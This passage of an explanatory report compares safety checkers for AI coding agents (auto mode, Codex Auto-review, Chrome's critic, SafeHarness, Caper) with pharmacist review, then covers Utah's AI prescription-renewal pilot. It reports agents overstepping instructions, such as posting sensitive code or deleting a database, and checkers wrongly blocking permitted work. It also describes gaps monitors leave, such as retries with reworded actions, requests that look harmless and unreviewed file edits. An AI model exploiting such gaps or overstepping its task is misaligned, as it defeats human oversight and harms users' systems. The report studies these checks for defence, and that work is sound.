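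Leaving out results prevents the classifier from determining where a detail came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123", it may have looked up the ID or made it up. The classifier also can't read the contents of a file that the agent is about to delete. Pharmacy software has a similar problem when it calculates a dose without the patient's kidney test results.

The classifier is supposed to evaluate what a command does, regardless of how it looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script. If the agent strings several commands together, the classifier treats them as one action.

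### Block rules, exceptions and consent

The classifier's rules are written in ordinary prose, and Anthropic ranks them. A hard deny blocks an action whatever the user says. A soft deny also blocks it, unless a listed exception applies or the user has asked for that exact action.

At launch, more than twenty block rules covered destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. The list is now much longer and includes "terraform destroy", merging a code change that no human has approved, and disabling a test that protects a login.

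One rule blocks a command to delete a folder if the command gives the folder's name only as a variable that the classifier can't trace. The agent can clear the block by writing out the actual path. The quickest way past the block is to supply the missing information, as with the hospital rule that held back chemotherapy until the patient had a hepatitis B test.

The exceptions cover routine work, such as installing software the project already lists or deleting jobs the agent itself created in the session. Anthropic has also loosened some rules. In March, auto mode blocked uploads straight to a project's main branch, but it now allows them by default. It still checks the contents and takes more care with branches whose names suggest a live release.

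The classifier treats anything outside the project folder and its usual servers as external until someone configures it otherwise. A company can describe its trusted servers in a settings file, but the classifier ignores such descriptions inside the project so that a downloaded project can't set its own permissions.

The rules on consent are strict. "Force-push this branch" authorizes a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. "Clean up the repo" doesn't, and neither does "You can force-push", because it doesn't name the branch. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction. An approval covers one action unless the user says the approval is a standing one (Anthropic).

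Users can set limits the same way. If a user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks deployments until the user lifts the limit, even if the agent decides that the review has happened. But the classifier finds the limit by rereading the conversation, so the limit is lost if the software shortens a long conversation and drops that message. A fixed deny rule is safer for actions that must not happen.

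In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged the user's consent, treating an approval as covering more than it did. For example, a user who said to clean up a proposed code change had not agreed to a force-push. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warns that the classifier may also miss a risk because it lacks information about the user's systems.

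Under today's rules, auto mode would probably have stopped the DataTalks.Club deletion, because Grigorev never asked for "terraform destroy" himself. But he could then have approved the command by name, and he might have done so.

### What happens after a denial

A blocked agent receives the reason, usually just the name of the rule, and an instruction to look for a safer method rather than try to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user can also open a list of recently blocked actions and let the agent retry one. If the classifier doesn't return a verdict, the action doesn't run.

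Some agents run with nobody to ask. In March, such a run ended when the agent reached either limit. Now the agent keeps working, though the blocked action still doesn't happen. This avoids losing hours of work over a few false alarms, but gives an unsupervised agent more chances to find a wording that passes the check.

An agent can also hand part of its task to another agent, called a subagent. The first agent's instructions look like a user's to the subagent, so everything the subagent does seems authorized. The classifier therefore reviews the instructions before the subagent starts, each action while it works, and its whole record when it finishes. If the last review finds a problem, the first agent still gets the subagent's report, with a warning at the top.

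### The August and October changes

Anthropic described three additions in August 2026. One was the hard deny, which by default blocks sending code or secrets to an outsider unless the user leaves auto mode or runs the command by hand. Another makes the classifier's decision depend on whether an upload's destination is public, private or trusted, since the same upload can be routine or a leak depending on who can read it.

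The last concerns the state of the user's work. The command "git reset --hard" discards any changes the user hasn't saved to the project's history. Claude Code now checks for unsaved changes before a command like this and gives the classifier the result. Of everything in auto mode, this is closest to a pharmacist looking up an allergy, because the classifier gets a relevant fact about the particular case, taken from the record at the moment of action and not from the agent.

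Auto mode became the default for Claude Code's individual and team plans that month. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. It is also on by default in Claude Science, where it covers running code and calling other services, according to Anthropic's (2026) release notes. Current versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, but organizations set up to comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start with manual approval.

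### Codex and Chrome

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox and has to ask before acting outside it. Auto-review sends that request to a separate Codex agent instead of the user. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative count from inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

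OpenAI's reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's classifier does. According to *Auto-review*, the reviewer sees the user's messages, the updates the agent has shown the user, and relevant commands with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. OpenAI has since released a newer version, which may differ.

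Codex stops a turn after three refusals in a row or ten among the turn's last fifty reviews. A user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the retry goes back to the reviewer, which can refuse again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

Auto-review's main limit is that it covers only requests to leave the sandbox. If the agent deletes the wrong file in a folder it has permission to change, the deletion runs without review. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a model hiding its aims could write a request that looks harmless.

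Chrome's checker, the User Alignment Critic, receives the least information. It compares each proposed action with the user's stated goal, but sees only a summary of the action ("metadata") and nothing from the web page. Berschadski (2026) confirms in *Future Mode Part 2* that this was still the design in August 2026. If the critic vetoes an action, it returns the reason to the planning model, which can then try again. After repeated failures, control can return to the user. The critic can detect that an agent sent to buy a T-shirt is trying to send an email, but it is less likely to detect that the shirt is the wrong size if only the page gives the size.

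### The SafeHarness cascade

*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that examines an action more closely if simple rules can't settle it. The system first confirms that the agent may use the tool, then scores the tool call's risk from 0 to 1 based on the tool, the details of the command and the files involved. Deleting a whole database scores 0.95. An action that scores below a lower threshold runs immediately, and one that scores at or above an upper threshold never runs.

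Suppose the thresholds are 0.3 and 0.8. A file search that scores 0.1 runs, and the database deletion doesn't. A command to email a customer list scores 0.5, so it goes to a judge, a separate model that reads the command and the agent's recent reasoning. The judge classifies the command as safe, unsafe or uncertain.

If the judge model is uncertain, the system gives it the agent's full chain of reasoning and the source of each piece of content. The model then assesses whether the action resulted from the user's own intent or from instructions planted by an attacker. If it attributes the action to an attacker, the system blocks the action, restores an earlier saved state and restricts the agent's tools. This assessment is still only the model's judgment, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it approximates a formal causal test.

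The causal question works much better for hijacking than for overeagerness. When the PocketOS agent deleted a storage volume, nobody had attacked the agent or asked for the deletion, so neither answer fits. A judge forced to choose might well pick the user's intent, since the agent was working on the user's task. The upper threshold is flawed in a different way, because it blocks the deletion of a database even if the user asked for it and the database is an empty test copy.

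### What each checker sees

| Checker | What it receives | What it doesn't receive |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | User's messages, most commands, standing instructions, some facts about unsaved work | Agent's explanations, tool results |
| Auto-review | User's messages, agent's visible updates, relevant commands and results | Agent's hidden reasoning |
| Chrome's critic | User's goal, summary of the action | Content of web pages |
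| SafeHarness judge | Command, agent's reasoning, sources of content if uncertain | Text that earlier filters removed |

A pharmacist's review is most like Auto-review, because the pharmacist has access to both the record and the doctor's explanation. Explanations can mislead pharmacists too, as the "okay" from the doctor's office did in the Missouri case, so it seems sensible to withhold the agent's arguments. Withholding tool results is harder to justify if the aim is to judge whether an action is appropriate, because the results often contain the deciding facts. Auto mode's check for unsaved work is a good compromise, since Claude Code obtains the fact itself and the agent can't slant it.

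### Signed confirmations from outside sources

Another way to get reliable facts is to ask the organizations that hold them. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes that an agent should have no power to carry out certain high-risk actions until independent sources confirm that the conditions for those actions are met. The paper calls these confirmations attestations.

One of its examples is a medical agent trying to prescribe a controlled drug. The agent declares this to a central hub, which replies with a random identification number and a list of the confirmations the hub needs from the patient's health record, a drug-interaction service and a service that checks DEA licences. Each source signs its answer with its own digital key, and the signature also covers the identification number and an expiry time. The agent carries the answers back to the hub but can't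 forge them or reuse them for another prescription.

The hub verifies the signatures and checks that every answer is present, current and meant for this request. It then applies a fixed rule that the interaction check must be clear, the licence must be valid and cover this class of drug, and the patient must be at least 18. If the patient has transferred from elsewhere, the hub also requires proof that the earlier medical records were released through the same system. It refuses the request if any condition fails.

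The example does test whether an action is appropriate, but only narrowly. The rule doesn't cover dose, allergies or duplicate drugs, so a tenfold overdose would pass. Someone could add those checks, but a yes-or-no answer on interactions would still be too crude for a pair like lithium and a diuretic. To allow that pair, the hub would need confirmation that someone had arranged blood tests, and a rule that accepts that confirmation.

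The expiry time reduces the risk that facts will change between the check and the action, but doesn't remove it. In Muro's example, a confirmation valid for ten minutes would have let the supplier payment through despite the fraud review. For facts that can change suddenly, Salfeld-Nebgen recommends very short expiry times or a second check just before execution.

A signature also proves who gave the answer but not that the answer is true, and the hub can't check whether the agent's request matches what the user wanted. Salfeld-Nebgen compares this to a doctor who meets every formal requirement but prescribes for an illegitimate purpose, which is also how a pill mill passes a licence check. The design is a proof of concept. Collecting several confirmations for every action would be too slow for routine work.

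### Asking the user

Only the user can say what a vague request meant, so every product has a way to ask them. Chrome asks before the agent visits a banking or medical site on a fixed list, signs in with a saved password, or takes a step such as making a payment or sending a message. Sometimes the user must complete the last step. Anthropic's browser agent may not make purchases or permanently delete files, even with the user's permission.

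A prompt's usefulness depends on how well it describes the action. Many prompts show the command but not its effect, so a user who approves a deletion may not know what it will remove. Frequent prompts also cause alert fatigue.

Auto mode reduces the number of prompts, but it also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions. This works poorly for a request like "clean up old branches", because the user may learn that the request was ambiguous only after the classifier has blocked something. Users who always want to decide on certain actions themselves can add a rule that forces a prompt, and the rule still applies in auto mode.

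### Authorization or appropriateness

In computer security, "authorization" often has a broad meaning. Surapani and colleagues use it to include the scope of the task and the user's consent, which covers part of what a pharmacist would call appropriateness. In the table, it means only entitlement.

| Design | Does it test authorization or appropriateness? | What context does it need? |
|---|---|---|
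| Fixed rules | Authorization | The command and the list of rules |
| Checks on a command's effect | Neither; they test whether the command is sound as written | Installed programs and the current files |
| Rules for one task | Authorization, limited to what the task needs | The user's request and the sites or tools it calls for |
| A second model | Appropriateness, mainly whether the action fits the user's request | The conversation, the action and the current state of whatever it will change |
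| Signed confirmations | Both, but only for conditions someone has written down | Current facts from reliable outside records |
| Asking the user | Both | A clear account of the effect, and the user's attention |

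## How many unsuitable agent actions the checks catch

A checker's misses are as hard to count in agent review as in pharmacist review, because someone other than the checker has to know which actions were unsuitable. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first estimates for their own products. Outside researchers later tested those products on tasks with known answers and found much higher miss rates than the companies had estimated.

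### Anthropic's first figures

In March 2026, Anthropic reported how auto mode's classifier performed on three sets of actions. The table compares the fast filter alone with the full pipeline, in which a slower review rechecks the actions the filter flags.

| Test | Fast filter alone | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions: wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
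| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower review removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it more than doubles the misses.

The 17% miss rate represents nine of 52 actions, so allowing for sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, just as a pharmacy's incident reports exclude unnoticed prescribing errors.

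In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but interpreted vague consent too broadly, much as the Missouri pharmacist did with the "okay" from the doctor's office. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

OpenAI's figures for Codex look better. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review refused 90.3% of overeager actions, but these were synthetic cases, which may be easier to recognize than real ones. Auto-review also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved themselves. Some of its refusals in the remaining 0.9% may have been correct, because users approve nearly everything.

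### How many blocks are right

When dangerous actions are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false positive rate is low, as happens with drug alerts. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous and an agent takes 100,000 actions. At Anthropic's March rates, the full pipeline blocks 83 of the 100 dangerous actions and about 400 of the 99,900 safe ones, so about 17% of its blocks are correct. The fast filter alone blocks 93 dangerous actions and about 8,490 safe ones, so about 1% of its blocks are correct. Adding the slower review lets ten more dangerous actions through but prevents about 8,100 false alarms.

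A doctor would soon stop reading warnings that were right one time in six. This accuracy is less of a problem in auto mode because the blocked agent has to respond, rather than a tired person. A false alarm usually leads to one retry.

The share of blocks that are correct depends heavily on the assumed rate of dangerous actions. If 1 action in 100 is dangerous, about two-thirds of the full pipeline's blocks are correct. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a block, and cites this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But with a false positive rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with around 26 actions would include a block even if the agents never attempted anything dangerous.

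### How often agents exceed their instructions

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents overstep when nothing stops them. They built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases and ran each with four models, three agent programs and two levels of reasoning effort. The agents did something outside the user's instructions in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across set-ups.

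In one task, the user asked the agent to diagnose an error and let it consult an online forum. The agent used the user's account to post sensitive code there, then reported the correct fix. A benchmark that measured only whether the agent solved the problem would have counted this as a success.

More reasoning barely changed how often agents overstepped (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort). In matched tasks, ordinary pressures led to unsuitable actions more often than an attacker's planted instructions did (23.5% against 17.6%). Agents overstepped about as often when the action would cause no direct harm as when it would, so a checker that tests only for destruction or leaks would miss many cases.

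The 19.2% can't serve as the danger rate in the calculation above because it counts whole runs, not single actions, and because Zhang and colleagues designed the tasks to tempt the agents.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model and the type of task, although agents may ask more often when they are already being careful. The "user" was a model that refused any proposal outside the task, and real users are much less reliable at this.

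### People at the approval prompt

For a study published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

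Of 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

This decline is better evidence of alert fatigue than an override rate would be, because every planted command should have been refused. Fatigue may not have caused all of it, though, since the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through quickly from the start.

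Anthropic sells the product it tested, and it published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The testers weren't risking their own projects, so they were probably less careful than someone whose live database was at risk. Anthropic describes the commands only as clearly dangerous, and a classifier can catch an obviously destructive command more easily than a plausible step that goes slightly beyond the request. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in the study, even though a tester who refused every command would have had a perfect score.

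Even so, these limits probably don't explain the whole gap, because real users would have to be more than six times as vigilant as the testers to match the classifier.

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have been only slightly better than using the classifier alone. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and testers refused only six of those, so 110 would still have run. Compared with testers alone, using both checks would have cut the misses from 910 to 110.

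A second checker helps most when it misses different cases from the first. If the testers had caught the classifier's misses at their overall rate, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. They caught fewer than half that many, so the commands that got past the classifier probably looked more innocent to people too.

Developers describe themselves as more attentive than the testers were. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of the 107 people who answered the questions on permissions said they read requests carefully, and 20.6% said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. About three-quarters said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges. Some may well do so, but most testers approved the planted commands even though those were dangerous too.

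Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. In those sessions, even a classifier that misses 17% of overeager actions is a large improvement over no check.

A checker that finds every problem can still fail if it leaves the decision to a person. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Some participants decided on every action themselves, some had a model review the actions first, and some wrote standing rules. The model flagged all seven overreaching actions and three others for the user to decide on.

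Salerno and colleagues report that the standing rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and that people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions across the study. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", which sent the decisions back to the approval prompt. These approvals are a good reason to send a blocked action back to the agent, as auto mode does, before involving the user.

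### Real sessions and deliberate attacks

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety system had flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

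This comparison uses real projects, unlike the tester study, but nobody assigned users to a mode, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety system flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, auto mode would look safer than it was.

Anthropic also had outside firms attack the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the ones Apollo shared. The miss rate across all the attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

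Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks off, so this is little evidence that the checker helps. Auto-review made a clearer difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reducing the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

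### When the request doesn't state its limits

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test of auto mode, using 128 scenarios that deliberately leave the limits of a request unclear. Auto mode missed most of the out-of-scope actions, a far worse result than Anthropic's own. This was partly because agents often achieved the same effect by editing files inside the project, and the classifier doesn't review those edits. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the workload and don't claim that it contradicts Anthropic's figure, which came from ordinary use.

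In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 93%, and Qwen Code's approved 80%. The checkers were not significantly more likely to block an out-of-scope action than a permitted one.

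In one scenario, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of work tickets but doesn't say whose files. The benchmark allows the agent to delete only the user's own. When an agent proposed deleting a colleague's file, the checker approved it. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke only rules that, like this one, appeared neither in the request nor in the results of earlier commands.

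A careful person with the same information might have approved many of these actions too, so the miss rates partly reflect how little the checkers knew. A cautious checker could still have noticed that the request was ambiguous and blocked the action until someone asked the user.

Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating which objects the agent could change, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

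| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20% to 26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The rates for the original requests differ slightly from the earlier ones because the checkers don't always make the same decision about the same action. For example, in three runs on the same 24 actions, Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16.

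The added sentence helped the agents more than it helped the checkers. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. But Yang and colleagues wrote the sentences from the benchmark's answers, and a busy user would probably leave something out.

Stronger models did not make up for a lack of clear limits. The checkers in Codex and Qwen Code did slightly worse with a stronger model. With Claude Opus 5.5, the number of unsuitable actions Claude Code's checker missed fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the model refused to answer at the slower review, which the software treats as a block. The number of permitted actions it wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

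Once the limits were explicit, more facts did help. In a common test set-up, showing the checker the results of earlier commands cut misses from 9% to 2%. The effect was largest for commands that cancel a job by its number, where misses fell from 60% to 4%, because the checker can't tell from the number alone who owns the job. This is evidence against auto mode's practice of withholding tool results, at least where the user has set clear limits. However, the researchers did not test whether an attacker could exploit those results.

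Codex's remaining errors resulted partly from policy. In one run with the limits stated, its checker rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorized. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the effect was small or reversible. A user who had just ruled out those 16 actions might not want them approved.

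*SudoBench* (2026) shows that the agents themselves also depend on context. It pairs an authorized request with an unauthorized one that looks identical unless the model has information about who may do what. Without that information, models handled both requests correctly in 5.8% of pairs. With it, they did so in about 50% of pairs on some kinds of task, but they still refused some authorized requests just because the data looked sensitive.

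### Checking what a command does

A clear request is not enough if the command doesn't show what it will do. Programmers often use the command "make clean" to delete temporary files, but what it deletes depends on a file in the project. It might remove a temporary folder in one project, and the source code and its whole history in another.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a checker called Caper that runs an agent's command before deciding whether to approve it. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the command with the internet disconnected, and gives a model a short report of what changed. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

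A test of Caper used 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task also has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Harm occurred in 71.6% of the dangerous tasks with no checker, 62.7% with auto mode and 7.8% with Caper. Caper blocked 1.0% of the safe versions.

When the same model had to decide from the conversation alone, harm fell to 17.6%, but the model also blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. It could be stricter about every suspicious command without being able to tell which ones were dangerous.

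Wu and colleagues designed these tasks to expose the weakness that Caper fixes. They also ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the 62.7% isn't quite a measurement of Anthropic's product. On a more varied set of 682 tasks from another team's benchmark, Caper's advantage was smaller but still substantial. Harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper, 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% with no checker.

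The trial run adds only about half a second to each approved command, but it can't show what a command would do outside the workspace. If an agent tried to delete a database at a cloud company, as in the PocketOS and DataTalks.Club cases, Caper could report the attempted connection but not what the company would have deleted.

### Invalid commands

Simpler software can catch commands that are wrong as written. Althoubi tested such a checker on 9,930 commands for 482 programs. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10.0% of the valid ones, or 7.0% when it skipped the most ambiguous options. The grammar and installation checks alone caught half the invalid commands.

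Four-fifths of the commands in this test were invalid, so 97.5% of the rejections were right. An agent that made so many mistakes would be useless, and the result would be very different for a more reliable one. If only 1 command in 100 were invalid and the check's error rates stayed the same, fewer than 9% of the rejections would be right. That supports Althoubi's suggestion to warn about doubtful options instead of blocking them.

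### What happens after a block

After a check blocks an action, some agents can't find an acceptable way to finish the task. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models as customer service agents for a simulated airline and shop. In some runs, a verifier checked each action against the company's rules and sent unacceptable ones back for revision.

The verifier intercepted up to 94% of the rule-breaking actions the agents proposed, but in every set-up, agents completed at most 5.3% of tasks without breaking a rule. The overall completion rate, which includes tasks where agents broke rules, barely changed. In the shop, the larger model completed 21.2% of tasks without a verifier and 21.5% with one that knew the company's rules, and it still broke a rule in nearly all of those tasks. The 94% figure therefore can't include every kind of violation.

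Most of the larger model's violations in the shop involved invented details. In one run without a verifier, a customer hesitated to share personal information, so the agent looked up an invented name and postcode, "John Doe" and 12345. The system accepted them, and the agent gained access to an account without confirming who the customer was.

Checking also made the agents process 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text, which raises the cost of running them. After a block, the agents completed the task in at most about a quarter of cases, and much less often in the harder ones. Larger models seem to recover better. Inside OpenAI, Codex found an acceptable alternative more than half the time when its actions were refused. The poor results from Sah and colleagues are mainly a warning for companies that hope to make a small, cheap agent safe by adding a checker.

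## Prescriptions written, renewed or checked by AI

In January 2026, Utah became the first US state to let an AI system renew prescriptions, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). The system belongs to Doctronic, which has an online health chatbot. When the AI renews a prescription, it is the requester and the pharmacist is still the checker. But the AI also does its own soundness check, because it has to judge whether a drug that once suited a patient still does.

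### What Utah allows

Since 2024, Utah has had an office that can temporarily waive rules so that companies can test AI, but the state hasn't changed its law on who may prescribe. The terms for Doctronic are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 for 12 months, with one possible extension. The state's licensing division promises not to penalize Doctronic for letting its AI authorize prescription renewals, or the doctors whose names appear on them, as long as the company keeps to the terms, though patients can still sue.

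The AI may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. It may not start a new drug or change a treatment. The list of about 190 drugs includes antidepressants, contraceptives, statins and some blood thinners. It leaves out controlled drugs, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests, according to the state office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

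A patient proves her identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or label. The system looks up her dispensing history through Surescripts, a prescription network, and refers her to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. It then asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, what else she takes, and whether she has had side effects, allergies, new illnesses or the right blood tests. Most of these questions are also part of drug use review, but the AI asks them before the pharmacist sees the order. Finally, it renews the prescription or refers the case to a doctor.

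### When a doctor has to look

Under the agreement, a Utah-licensed doctor reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Doctronic's founders described a different scheme to Fortune (2026), in which doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication and a random 10% after that. This would mean more review before the drugs are dispensed but much less in the middle phase.

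Either way, once the first phase ends, the pharmacist is the only person certain to look at a renewal before the patient takes the drug. With a 90-day supply, though, a doctor who reviews the renewal later might still be in time to stop the patient from taking most of the tablets.

A trial on 250 patients can also miss an uncommon danger. Even if the doctors found no dangerous renewals, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one patient in 80. The system was still in the first phase after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

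### The first five months

The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the rest. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the doctors thought 69% of the referrals were appropriate and 31% overly cautious. At these rates, 1,000 requests would divide as follows.

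| | AI recommends renewal | AI refers to a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor agrees | 655 | 193 |
| Doctor disagrees | 65 | 87 |

The AI's miss rate in the table is less reassuring than the 91%. The doctors saw a reason for caution in 258 of the 1,000 cases, and the AI had recommended renewal in 65 of them, or about 25%. It also referred about 12% of the cases that the doctors would have renewed.

A second doctor reviewed the cases where the first had wanted more information. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it raises agreement to 97% and lowers the miss rate to about 10%. But because the second doctor saw only those cases, the extra review could improve but not worsen the AI's score. A fairer test would also give a second doctor some of the renewals that the first had approved.

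The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention kidney disease, the AI and the doctor could both wrongly approve the renewal. The state has started an independent review. Its slides for the medical board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, report that doctors agree with the AI as often as with one another. This is encouraging, but the doctors and the AI could still make the same mistake if they all see the same incomplete history.

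Doctronic has also said that its AI matches doctors' decisions 99.2% of the time. That number comes from its study of 500 urgent-care video visits, which measured how often the AI's treatment plan aligned with the doctor's. Renewing a long-term drug is a different task, and agreement in the pilot has been lower.

After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Where its AI disagreed with doctors, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone trying to trick the system might exploit. A doctor had to authorize every renewal during this period, so the record can't show how safe the AI would be on its own. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

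Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it has been too cautious. That would help patients who now wait for a doctor unnecessarily, but a less cautious system may miss more problems. The five-month figures would no longer describe the adjusted system, and the doctors would need to review a new set of cases before reducing their oversight.

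### Objections from doctors and pharmacists

Utah's medical board learned of the agreement only after the system was live. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend it immediately, arguing that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce answered in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, but that applies only during the first phase. The state and the board have since formed a joint working group.

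The board's argument goes further than ordinary practice does. *Updates to Prescription Refills in Utah* (Sheard and Harvey, 2026) explains that since May 2026, a Utah doctor has been able to authorize up to two years of refills for an ordinary drug in one prescription. A better objection is that the same law lets a doctor set an earlier expiry date so that the patient has to come back for a check-up, and an AI renewal could let her skip it. Doctronic must limit how often it renews a drug without a visit, but the visit can be with a different clinician. Her usual doctor wouldn't know about the renewal without looking for it, according to David Nau, a pharmacy professor interviewed for Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026).

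The American College of Physicians (2026) asked the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors. The National Community Pharmacists Association sees promise for pharmacies' workflow and is taking a "wait and see" approach, according to a statement reproduced by Awesome Capital (2026).

The state office acknowledged in its May memorandum that a dispensing history leaves out test results and new diagnoses. It still recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their medical records or have a free video visit. By one estimate, 22% of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider, and a requirement could exclude many of the people the service is meant to help. The office also pointed out that Utah pharmacists can already give a 30-day emergency refill with only a dispensing record. It conceded that the comparison is imperfect, because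 a pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face and may know her.

The office also argued that the drug list already excludes the drugs for which full records matter most. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of its memorandum, which proposes requiring recent laboratory results for the diuretic chlorthalidone, the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel and two blood thinners. Chlorthalidone is the diuretic in Tenoretic, the tablet that Laverne DiGiovanni took with lithium. The blood test proposed for chlorthalidone measures kidney function and salts but not lithium, so the AI would still have to ask about lithium or find it in the dispensing history.

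For patients on the blood thinners or clopidogrel, the office wants the AI to ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations before each refill, and to send anyone who answers yes to a doctor. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. According to the state's slides, one drug has been removed, presumably flecainide.

### Who answers for a bad renewal

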